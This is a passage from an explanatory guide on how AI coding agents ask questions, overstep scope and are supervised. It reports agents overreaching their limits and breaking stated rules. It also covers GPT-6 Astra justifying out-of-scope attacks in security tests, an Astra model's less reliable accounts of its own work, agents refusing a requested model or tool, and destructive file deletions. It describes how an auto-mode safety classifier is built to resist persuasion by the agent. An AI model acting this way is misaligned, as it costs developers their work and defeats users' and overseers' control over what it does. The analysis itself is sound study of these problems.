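| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
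| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the models differed in how they responded to stronger encouragement to ask. It helped Sonnet 4 tell the two kinds of request apart, made Llama ask about nearly everything, and made Deepseek ask less. Qwen never asked. A line such as "ask if anything is unclear" may therefore have very different effects on different models, and a developer should check its effect when she switches models.

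In a separate test, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. This raised the success rate on vague requests by up to 74 per cent over no interaction (a rise from 20 to about 35 per cent would be that large). Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its success rate with the full reports, reaching 89 per cent of it. It asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen asked roughly six, but they got similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. The simulated user had the full report and always cooperated, so gains with real users may be smaller.

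### Asking good questions

Agents are much better at asking when someone tells them to. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents on three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One version left out the goal, another removed technical constraints, and the last replaced a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". The agents were instructed to clarify the request, so the test measures the quality of their questions, not their willingness to ask. In their first replies, the agents' questions covered 77 to 87 per cent of the key points on average.

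The agents differed more over a whole conversation. GPT5-Coder recovered 95 per cent of the missing constraints in an average of 1.5 turns each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 per cent and took 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask about one thing and wait for the answer before identifying what else it needed to ask. GPT5-Coder usually put its questions in one message, so it interrupted the developer less often.

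Loose terms caused the most trouble. GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of the problems after clarification and 9 per cent when it had to guess, but only 7 per cent if the problem contained a loose term. An agent can notice that a sorting order is missing, but a loose term such as "clean up" looks like a complete instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that leading models have largely solved ambiguity detection in standard tasks. That may be true for short problems where the gap is visible in the text, but HiL-Bench's results show it isn't true for gaps that appear halfway through a job.

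Separating the search for missing information from the coding can get an existing model to ask more questions. Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this in *Ask or Assume?* with a multi-agent system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system solved 69.4 per cent of a set of vague programming tasks, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

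*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach still often misses necessary questions. Its method collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the code does. This fits the calculation above, since a wrong guess does no harm if every answer leads to the same program. With a limit of five questions, the method balanced precision and recall better than three earlier methods on models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code.

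### When the answer arrives

A question usually becomes less valuable as the work goes on, because the agent has more to redo. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from requests and supplying it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. These are the shares of code-repair tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, in per cent:

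| Missing information | Supplied after 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| A rule or limit | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Which data to use | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

Even very late answers helped on these tasks, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each group had only 21 to 31 cases, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Timing mattered more in another benchmark, which consists of short tasks with outside tools. Agents that learned the goal after 10 per cent of the work solved 78 per cent of those tasks, compared with 50 per cent for those that learned it after 30 per cent and 40 per cent for those that never learned it.

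The researchers also recorded when agents chose to ask questions, rather than asking on a fixed schedule, using 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asked too much. That is hard to tell from the rate alone, because every request lacked something, though some of the gaps were harmless.

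The best time to ask is therefore as soon as the agent notices the gap, which may not be at the start. On the orders page, the agent could ask about numbered links straight away, but would have to read the server code before asking whether to change it.

### Why agents ask too little

Most coding benchmarks give the agent a supposedly complete description, provide nobody to answer questions, and score only the finished code. When something is unclear, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, so guessing is the better choice even if the guess is very unlikely to be right. Trinh and colleagues point out that a lucky guess earns the same score as an answer the agent checked with a person. If companies train models on similar tasks, the models will learn to guess.

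This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks alone can't prove it, because the explanation depends on how each company trains its models. Qwen 3 Coder's behaviour fits it well. In Ambig-SWE, the model followed a fixed routine for repairing code and didn't ask questions, even when the prompt required them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to add a separate phase in which it could only ask questions. Even after the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again.

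The descriptions in these benchmarks are also less complete than they seem. *TestJack* judged 29 of the 113 task descriptions in DeepSWE to be underspecified, although they were written from scratch and reviewed. Two of those descriptions allowed two sensible readings, and in every run the auditors examined, the agent chose a different reading from the one in the reference solution. All of these runs passed the official tests, so an agent could not have learned from its score that there was a choice to ask about.

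### Training agents to ask

Training can change this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks of each kind. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. On new tasks, the trained model asked more precise questions, found more blockers and solved more problems. Training on database queries also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask.

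A wasted question loses only 0.1 points under these rewards. In a task with four blockers, a successful question earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of the final point, or 0.55 in total. A question is then worth asking if its chance *q* of finding a new blocker is above about 15 per cent (where 0.55*q* = 0.1(1 − *q*)). A busy developer might want a higher threshold. Every training task also contained blockers, so the model had no practice at handling a complete request without asking questions.

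Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) put more weight on the user's time. They removed information from bug reports and found that an agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Removing error messages seemed to do the most harm, though the ranking is uncertain. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask for information that affects success and that a user is likely to have. For example, a user can say which web address appears in an error message, but probably not which internal error-handling code failed.

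The coding agent solved 36.8 per cent of the tasks whether it was given answers to CLARITI's questions or to GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. However, CLARITI asks all its questions before the coding starts, so it would miss gaps that only appear during the work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar idea to agents that search databases or change orders, and rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

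### Several agents and one developer

If a request leaves eight choices open and the agent asks about each one separately, at 5 minutes a question, the developer loses 40 minutes, as much time as she would have lost to one wrong guess. She may also have several agents running. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two Codex agents that need the same person at once. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day, while the other is building a checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

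The paper's mathematical model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can search the project's records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to each delay, search, interruption and answer, and the aim is to minimize the total.

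Searching first can save a question, but each failed search makes the next less promising. Let *r* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*r* *s* (1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)^*k*)

If *r* and *s* are both 0.5, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to 17 per cent after one failure, 10 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three, so at some point asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

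An agent with other work to do can sometimes benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. But if it asks a question it could have answered itself, it may delay another agent that has to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each task separately can always give the best result. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

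The model assumes that answers are always correct and that a central controller makes every decision, using known probabilities of finding information in the records. Real harnesses don't have such reliable estimates, so the savings may not carry over. A developer can still use the same ideas by telling her agents to search the project before asking, collect their questions into one message, and keep working on whatever the answers won't affect.

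## How far the agent follows its own judgement, and when it breaks stated limits

When an agent doesn't find an answer in the project or ask for one, it has to use its own judgement. The model's habits can explain why the agent chose infinite scroll for the orders page. But the developer had also written "keep the change small", and habits alone don't explain why the agent broke a limit it had read.

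### Where a model's habits come from

A language model first learns to continue text and code, which gives it default choices for when a request is vague. The company developing the model then trains it on answers the model itself wrote. This training shapes how much the model does without being asked.

One method is preference training. People, or another model standing in for them, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to give every answer a score, *r*, that predicts those picks, usually with this formula:

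P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The company then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible balance between the two gives

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer a script with extra error checks and 40 per cent prefer the bare version. The difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model used to write both versions equally often and β is 0.1, it will now add the checks 98 per cent of the time. The judges who prefer the bare version will then get the checks in almost every script, even though the majority against them was small. Real training mixes many rewards and never reaches this ideal balance, so the figure shows only the direction of the effect. Judges also don't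 have to maintain the code they compare, so they may choose a thorough-looking script even if its eventual owner would have preferred a shorter one.

Companies also train models on outcomes that a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program tests each attempt, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This needs no human judges, but ordinary tests only check what the code does. A one-file solution and a six-file solution earn the same reward if both pass, unless the company adds a separate check on how the agent solved the task.

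The third influence is a document in which the company describes how its models should behave. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its document directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and rank responses. OpenAI trains its models towards its own document, the Model Spec, but acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect it (OpenAI, 2025). A passage in either document is good evidence of what the company wants, but weaker evidence of what an agent will do.

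### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec passages below date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own capabilities, plus some small edits. None of the listed changes concerns scope or side effects, so the October 2025 wording on those subjects is probably still current.

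Anthropic and OpenAI both want their agents to look beyond the literal wording of a request. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but never to pursue goals beyond those the instructions state or logically require.

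The two documents give similar advice on several situations that come up in coding:

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves a detail open | Assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want; if intent is unclear, make a safe guess and state assumptions, or ask | Take the most plausible reading, and ask if the ambiguity is genuine |
| The agent sees a chance to do more | Tell the user and seek approval if a broader scope would help substantially | Point out other bugs, but don't necessarily fix them |
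| The agent disagrees with the user's method | Push back politely, then respect the user's decision | Voice the concern, then try to do it the user's way |
| Departing from the user's wishes seems justified | Keep to the agreed scope, even if going beyond it seems best for the user | Take the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining |

On this advice, an agent that found the slow server code behind the orders page should have told the developer. It should also have mentioned the library before adding it, since it was up to her to decide what counted as "small".

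OpenAI says an agent and its user should agree on a scope, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when the agent must stop for approval. Side effects include deleting files, spending money, sending messages and gaining access to new systems. Within the agreed scope, the agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and should make a backup or do a trial run before taking any that aren't. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, because people then start approving everything automatically.

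The weak point is the shared understanding. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user turns on automatic edits in a coding app and asks the model to fix a memory leak in one function. The edit appears directly in the user's file, and the product's design sets the scope without anyone writing it down. That works for a single function. The developer of the shop website also had a scope in mind, one file and no new dependencies, but the agent had only the word "small" to go on, so it could stay within the scope as it understood it and still go well beyond hers.

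Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they try to get good behaviour. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting strict rules, and accepts somewhat less predictability so that its models can better handle cases no rule anticipated. OpenAI also relies on judgement in many places, but says its written defaults are partly meant to make models more predictable. For example, someone who asks for code might want a detailed explanation or just code that runs, and a model that reasons from general principles each time could answer differently on different days. The companies' documents describe aims, and a model trained on rules can also apply them unpredictably, so this difference doesn't show that Claude surprises developers more often than OpenAI's models do.

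### Overreach

Tang's study of 20,574 sessions found two recurring patterns of overreach. An agent may treat a question as permission to edit, or a narrow task as permission for a much larger one, adding infrastructure or changing the architecture.

Agents have trouble telling whether a question calls for an answer or an action, because people often phrase requests as questions. "Can you shorten this table?" asks for an edit, and "Why is this table so long?" asks for an explanation, but "Why is this table still so long?" could be either. The companies also want their models to act on unstated requests. OpenAI expects a model that receives a bare error message to explain it, and one that receives code with failing tests to fix the code. An agent trained to infer unstated requests will sometimes infer one that the user didn't intend.

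An unwanted edit wastes more of a developer's time than an unwanted explanation. If she wanted an edit and got an explanation, she types "yes, do it" and loses perhaps a minute. If she wanted an explanation and got an edit, she has to notice the change, read it and undo it, which might take five minutes. Let *q* be the chance that she wanted the edit. Editing straight away wastes less time on average only if 5(1 − *q*) is less than *q*, so the agent should be more than 83 per cent sure before it edits. An agent that edits whenever it thinks she is slightly more likely than not to want an edit will often annoy her.

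A narrow task usually widens in steps that each look reasonable. An agent asked to add page links to a list of orders finds that the server sends every order at once, so it changes the server code. It then notices that the customer list has similar code and moves the code for both lists into a shared component. This breaks the customer list's tests, so the agent rewrites them. The developer asked only for the page links. OpenAI wants every action to be proportionate to the objective, and a developer can check this by asking whether her request would fail without the change. Here, the page links need the server change but not the shared component.

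Tang and colleagues found that misread intent and overreach occurred in the same session 1.39 times as often as chance would predict, the strongest link between any two symptoms. Some agents that seem overeager are therefore working on the wrong task because they misunderstood the request. Among episodes with a visible resolution, developers took the work back themselves in 13.33 per cent of overreach cases, more than twice the overall share. The researchers' explanation is that clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to reverse.

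Session logs can't show how much an instruction like "change nothing else" reduces overreach. They include cases where an agent ignored the instruction and the developer complained, but nobody has counted how often developers wrote it and got what they wanted. Controlled tests offer indirect evidence that wording matters. In TiGanEval, the benchmark with incomplete instructions, models missed many more of the owner's requirements when told to treat the request as complete. An instruction strong enough to stop an agent from adding a library may also stop it from reading the server code, so developers have to say which kind of initiative they don't want.

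### Defaults that override a stated preference

Sometimes the developer states a preference but the agent follows its usual practice anyway. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.91 per cent of constraint violations to this. One agent refused to use the model a developer asked for, gpt-oss:20b, because the agent's knowledge of available models was out of date. Another was supposed to write a minimal script but added checks for unusual input, although the data had already passed validation. A third declined to take a screenshot of a web page even though it had access to Playwright, a tool that controls a browser.

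These cases need different remedies. The agents that refused the model and the screenshot had a false belief, which repeating the instruction does little to correct. Having the agent list the installed models or tools probably helps more, because the output enters its context as evidence. The agent that added checks was instead following a general practice that many programmers would defend, so the developer can give it a reason to make an exception, such as "another program has already validated this file".

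Preference training should teach such exceptions as well as the habit. A judge who sees "keep it minimal" in the request will favour the bare script, and the reward model can learn that. How well it learns this depends on how many training requests state an unusual preference. A common preference such as "use TypeScript" has probably appeared very often. "Don't check this input" goes against ordinary good practice, so training has likely included fewer examples where obeying it was right.

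A model that follows a default over a stated preference is making an error by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI places many of its defaults at the lowest level of authority, where even a hint in the conversation can override them. The real share of such errors may be higher than 4.91 per cent, because annotators could choose this cause only if the default habit was visible in the log. They put 73.68 per cent of constraint violations in the general category of failure to follow a clear instruction.

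### Too many rules, or forgotten ones

To stay within a stated limit, an agent must still have the limit in its context, recognise that it applies to the next action, and give it more weight than whatever competes with it. Each proposed explanation for broken limits places the failure at a different point in this process, so we can check the explanations against the evidence.

A long list of instructions will produce some violations even if the agent follows each rule reliably. An agent that keeps each rule 98 per cent of the time, independently, keeps all of 10 rules in 82 per cent of tasks and all of 30 in 55 per cent. Overload is the stronger claim that the agent becomes less reliable on each rule as the list grows. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as prompts grew, which supports this, but the models they tested are old and weren't working as agents. The 2026 models in TiGanEval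 coped well with five stated requirements at once on software tasks. Overload may well explain broken rules in projects with pages of instructions, but it can't explain much about the orders page, where the developer set one limit in four words.

The logs offer only partial support for the idea that agents break rules in long sessions because they forget them. Forgetting is possible because the harness may replace the early conversation with a summary that omits a rule. Tang and colleagues report that command-line sessions run longer than editor sessions, with 59 developer messages against 25 at the 95th percentile, and that constraint violations make up a larger share of command-line episodes. If forgetting caused the difference, annotators should have named lost context as the cause more often on the command line, but they named it in 4.18 per cent of episodes there and 4.37 per cent in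 editors.

Forgetting could account for more than 4 per cent of episodes. GPT-5.4 did the annotation from shortened versions of the agents' turns, cut to as few as 500 characters each in very long sessions, and a log may not show when a summary replaced the conversation. But forgetting doesn't explain why some agents repeated a violation straight after the developer had reminded them of the rule, because the rule was then near the end of the prompt.

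### Conflicting instructions

An agent may also drop a limit because another instruction outranks it. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, the "developer", the "user", and finally guidelines. "Developer" here means whoever built the application, so the person who types a request into Codex is a user, even if she is a professional developer. If the harness's instructions are to finish without stopping and she tells the agent to check with her before each file, the harness's instructions take precedence.

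A developer's own messages can also conflict. When two instructions have equal authority, the later one replaces the earlier one if it contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. Suppose she asks for a small change and, two turns later, writes "it's still slow, please sort that out properly". She may think the change should still be small, while the agent takes "properly" as permission to make a larger one. OpenAI wants its models to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when in doubt, but a model can only do this if it recognises that the instruction is ambiguous.

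Developers seem to rarely contradict themselves openly. Tang and colleagues dropped a separate label for inconsistent instructions because it fitted only 0.11 per cent of episodes. But their logs contain only developer messages, agent responses and tool calls, so annotators can't see when a developer's instruction conflicts with the harness's system prompt. They would record such a conflict as disobedience or as a cause that can't be determined. If an agent keeps breaking one rule but follows the others, the developer can check the harness's debug view for a conflicting instruction.

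### Rewards for finishing

The remaining explanation is that training teaches agents to value a finished task over the limits on how to do it. Suppose an agent passes the tests 60 per cent of the time when it respects a limit and 70 per cent when it ignores it. If only the tests count, ignoring the limit earns 0.1 more reward on average, and training will reinforce it. To remove that advantage, the company can subtract a penalty, λ, for each violation it detects. If it detects a share *d* of them, the penalty works when

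*d*λ > 0.1

With perfect detection, any penalty above 0.1 is enough to deter violations. If a checker catches one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 0.4, and if nothing checks for violations, no penalty helps. It's easy to write a program that counts edited files, but much harder to write one that decides whether a change was "small" or whether the agent respected a request made in passing.

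Tang and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for the growing share of constraint violations in their logs, and another of their results fits it. Constraint violations occurred in the same session as faulty code only 0.71 times as often as expected by chance, and in the same session as wrong diagnoses 0.75 times as often. If agents broke limits because they were generally weak or confused, these problems should have occurred together more often than chance. Keeping to limits seems to be a separate skill, which training could neglect while improving the code.

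Some of the clearest evidence that agents can knowingly break a limit comes from security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and sometimes told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. In some runs it attacked other targets anyway. In its reasoning, the model sometimes acknowledged that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have suspected it was in a simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary programming.

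These results show that something outweighed the limit, but they don't identify the training reward as the cause. That would require comparing two copies of one model, one trained with a penalty for violations and one without. A reward for finishing also doesn't explain some familiar cases, such as an agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop. That looks more like a trained habit or a hidden instruction from the harness. Rewards for finishing are the most plausible cause when the broken limit stood between the agent and a working result. This includes the most serious episodes in the logs, since in most of the 11 that caused hard-to-reverse damage, the agent crossed an explicit boundary on what it was authorised to do.

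### GPT-6.1 Astra and changes between versions

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete, but it had become worse at staying within users' limits. It could carry on without asking for permission, sometimes used outside tools or services when that might be unsafe, and was less reliable in explaining what it had done.

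Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for "staying within scope and authorisation". One would expect a trade-off between persistence and restraint if training rewards completion more reliably than it punishes overstepping. But OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause at the time, and the press reports give no figures for how often the model overstepped.

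OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. A model's finished work could improve in this way even if the model were no better at staying within its authority while producing it.

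In 29.2 per cent of the security institute's simulation runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other projects use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did, although Eastern Eye notes that it faced fewer tests. Part of the increase across versions may reflect greater skill, because a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to complete it. The practical effect for a developer is similar either way, since a limit that once held because the agent couldn't get past it may stop holding after an upgrade.

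A prompt that worked well with one version can therefore work badly with the next. Suppose the developer's old model often stopped halfway, so she got into the habit of ending requests with "don't stop until everything works, and don't ask me questions". That helped with the old model, but a more persistent one can treat it as permission to install packages, edit the server or call an outside service. A prompt can also make a new model do too little. "Keep the change small" may be the right limit for a model that tends to change too much, while a more literal one may follow it so closely that it leaves the slow server code alone and doesn't mention it.

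The study of vague bug reports measured such reversals when it encouraged models more strongly to ask questions. Some models asked more, but Deepseek-v2 asked less. OpenAI doesn't seem to expect one prompt to suit all its models either. A July entry in Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, records new dedicated guides to using, migrating to and prompting eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6.

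After a model upgrade, it makes sense to rerun two or three old tasks on a copy of the project, once with the usual prompt and once without the sentences added to correct the old model's faults. If the shorter prompt works as well, those sentences no longer help and could do harm. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, but a new tendency to edit many more files should show up quickly.

### Narrow and broad delegation

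The developer can't remove the agent's judgement, but she can decide how much of the task depends on it. A narrow version of her request might read:

> Add numbered page links under the table on the orders page, with 20 orders to a page and the newest first. Edit only the file for that page, and don't add a library. If that can't work, stop and tell me why.

A broad version states the problem and leaves the solution open:

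> The warehouse staff refer to orders by page number, and the orders page has become too long and slow for them. Fix that in whatever way suits the project, and tell me what you changed and why.

How each one turns out depends on something she may not know, which is whether the server sends every order at once:

| | The page's own file is the only one that needs changing | The server code has to change too |
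|---|---|---|
| Narrow request | A small change that she can check in a minute | The agent stops and explains, or adds links to a page that stays slow |
| Broad request | The page works, perhaps with changes she didn't need | Probably a proper fix, in files she didn't expect |

How well the narrow request works depends on how well she knows the project. If she is wrong about the single file, the result depends on whether the agent follows the last sentence, and an agent that tends to finish rather than stop may add the links and report success. Each limit is also one more that the agent could break. But she can easily check whether the agent kept to the limits by looking at the list of changed files, without reading any code.

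The broad request works better when there are things she doesn't know, but it leaves her to review decisions at the end that she never considered. She has little basis for objecting to the library, since she told the agent to do whatever suited the project. She also relies more on the agent's account of what it did, and GPT-6.1 Astra's accounts got worse as it became more persistent.

Broad delegation makes most sense when she can easily judge the result and undo it, as with a prototype or a separate copy of the project. Narrow delegation suits code that she knows well and work that touches payments or customer data. For much ordinary work she can combine them, by letting the agent investigate freely and limiting what it may change:

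> Read whatever you need, including the server code, and find out why the orders page is slow. Then add numbered page links. You may edit the orders page and the code that supplies its data. Ask me before you change anything else or add a library.

This names the sub-goals, the acceptable changes and the point at which the agent must stop, which are the main parts of a scope as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI also recommends recording a cost limit and a time after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope, which would be excessive for page links but sensible for a job that runs overnight. The agent can still break any of these limits, because they are only text in the prompt. A limit that must hold whatever the model outputs belongs in the harness, which can refuse to run a command that breaks it.

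## Supervising the run and checking the result

The harness or operating system can only enforce limits that are simpler than a request. A setting can stop the agent from writing outside the project folder or from running a command before the developer approves it, but no setting can enforce "keep the change small". If something goes wrong anyway, how much the developer can recover depends on version control and backups.

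### Restricted folders

An agent that a developer starts from her own terminal can normally do anything her account can do, including deleting her family photos. A sandbox confines the agent to a closed-off environment, where the operating system blocks it from writing outside chosen folders or reaching the network. These blocks apply whatever the agent intended, so they stop accidental as well as deliberate attempts.

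Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a routine maintenance job in which Claude wrote a command to delete three project folders. The command also listed "~/", the developer's home directory, which holds her personal files and settings. Within seconds she lost documents, photos and stored passwords. A sandbox limited to the project, the kind of environment Docker sells, would have let the command delete the three folders but not the home directory.

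Codex has had similar accidents. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to change the variable that holds the home directory's location to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

A sandbox can't protect files in the folders it leaves open, and it takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A developer whose agent has to deploy a website must therefore make an exception for the actions that are hardest to undo.

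### Permission prompts

A permission prompt pauses the run until the developer approves an action. She can catch things no fixed rule covers, such as a new library for the orders page, but only if she reads the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Most of the permission prompts were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

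An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. This figure may understate how well developers do on their own machines, since the testers had no projects of their own at risk and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its own automated check. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell during sessions, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

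Many users turn off the permission prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves certain commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, and a script can delete files as easily as a shell command.

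### An automated check in place of the developer

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and decides whether an action may run. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check. For shell commands and most other actions, the classifier sees the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the developer to decide.

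The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which its own employees' agents had gone too far, and it let 17 per cent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the developer as having consented. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes changes for others to review) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Like the agent, the classifier has to interpret a short request, and it can make the same error.

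The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions on ordinary traffic. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, it would flag about five per thousand, four of them harmless, which is few enough for a developer to read properly. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt, and still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

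### Version control and outside backups

Git, the usual version control system, stores every committed version of a project's files. If the developer commits her work before the agent starts, she can compare the agent's version with her own and restore any tracked file. Git doesn't cover work she hasn't committed, files she has told it to ignore, or anything outside the project, such as a customer database. The stored versions are normally in a hidden folder inside the project, so the agent could delete them too.

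An outside backup is a copy that the agent can't reach. In *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve*, Lautier describes how Zac, an American mortgage seller, let Claude Code work overnight with permission checks turned off. On the night of 6 October 2026, the model, Opus 5.5, wrote a faulty command that wiped his main drive. He recovered 98 per cent of his files from a storage device on his network that had been copying the machine every evening. A backup like this doesn't include changes made since the last copy, and it can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

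### The 48,218 files

In two other cases from 2026, an agent destroyed a large part of a developer's work even though the agent had taken precautions. Both accounts come from the users' own posts, which can be wrong. In a case discussed on Hacker News, for example, a user blamed Claude Code for repeatedly destroying his uncommitted changes, then found that the cause was a tool he had built.

In one of the two cases, the developer, whom the agent called Craig, had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he told the agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

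TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to remove the old one. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look normal but lead to another location on the computer, in this case the live project. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

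The agent seems to have believed that everything under the mirror's folder was a disposable copy. Its script included a guard against links that led elsewhere, but the guard failed, and accounts differ on why. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that it covered symbolic links, which Windows treats differently from junctions, while TechRadar reports that it protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them.

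Either way, this differs from the broken limits in the previous section, because the agent was trying to leave the originals alone but was wrong about where they were. Anthropic would class this as an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect. Repeating "don't touch the originals" would not have corrected the agent's belief, but telling it that the mirror contained links to live files might have.

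The developer apparently assumed that work on a test copy couldn't affect the original. He may also have counted on Git to undo mistakes, but the script deleted most of Git's stored data too. The surviving index listed 7,221 file paths but not their contents. He admitted he had not been using GitHub properly, so there was no outside copy to restore. Watching the screen would hardly have helped, since the script deleted more than 500 files a second.

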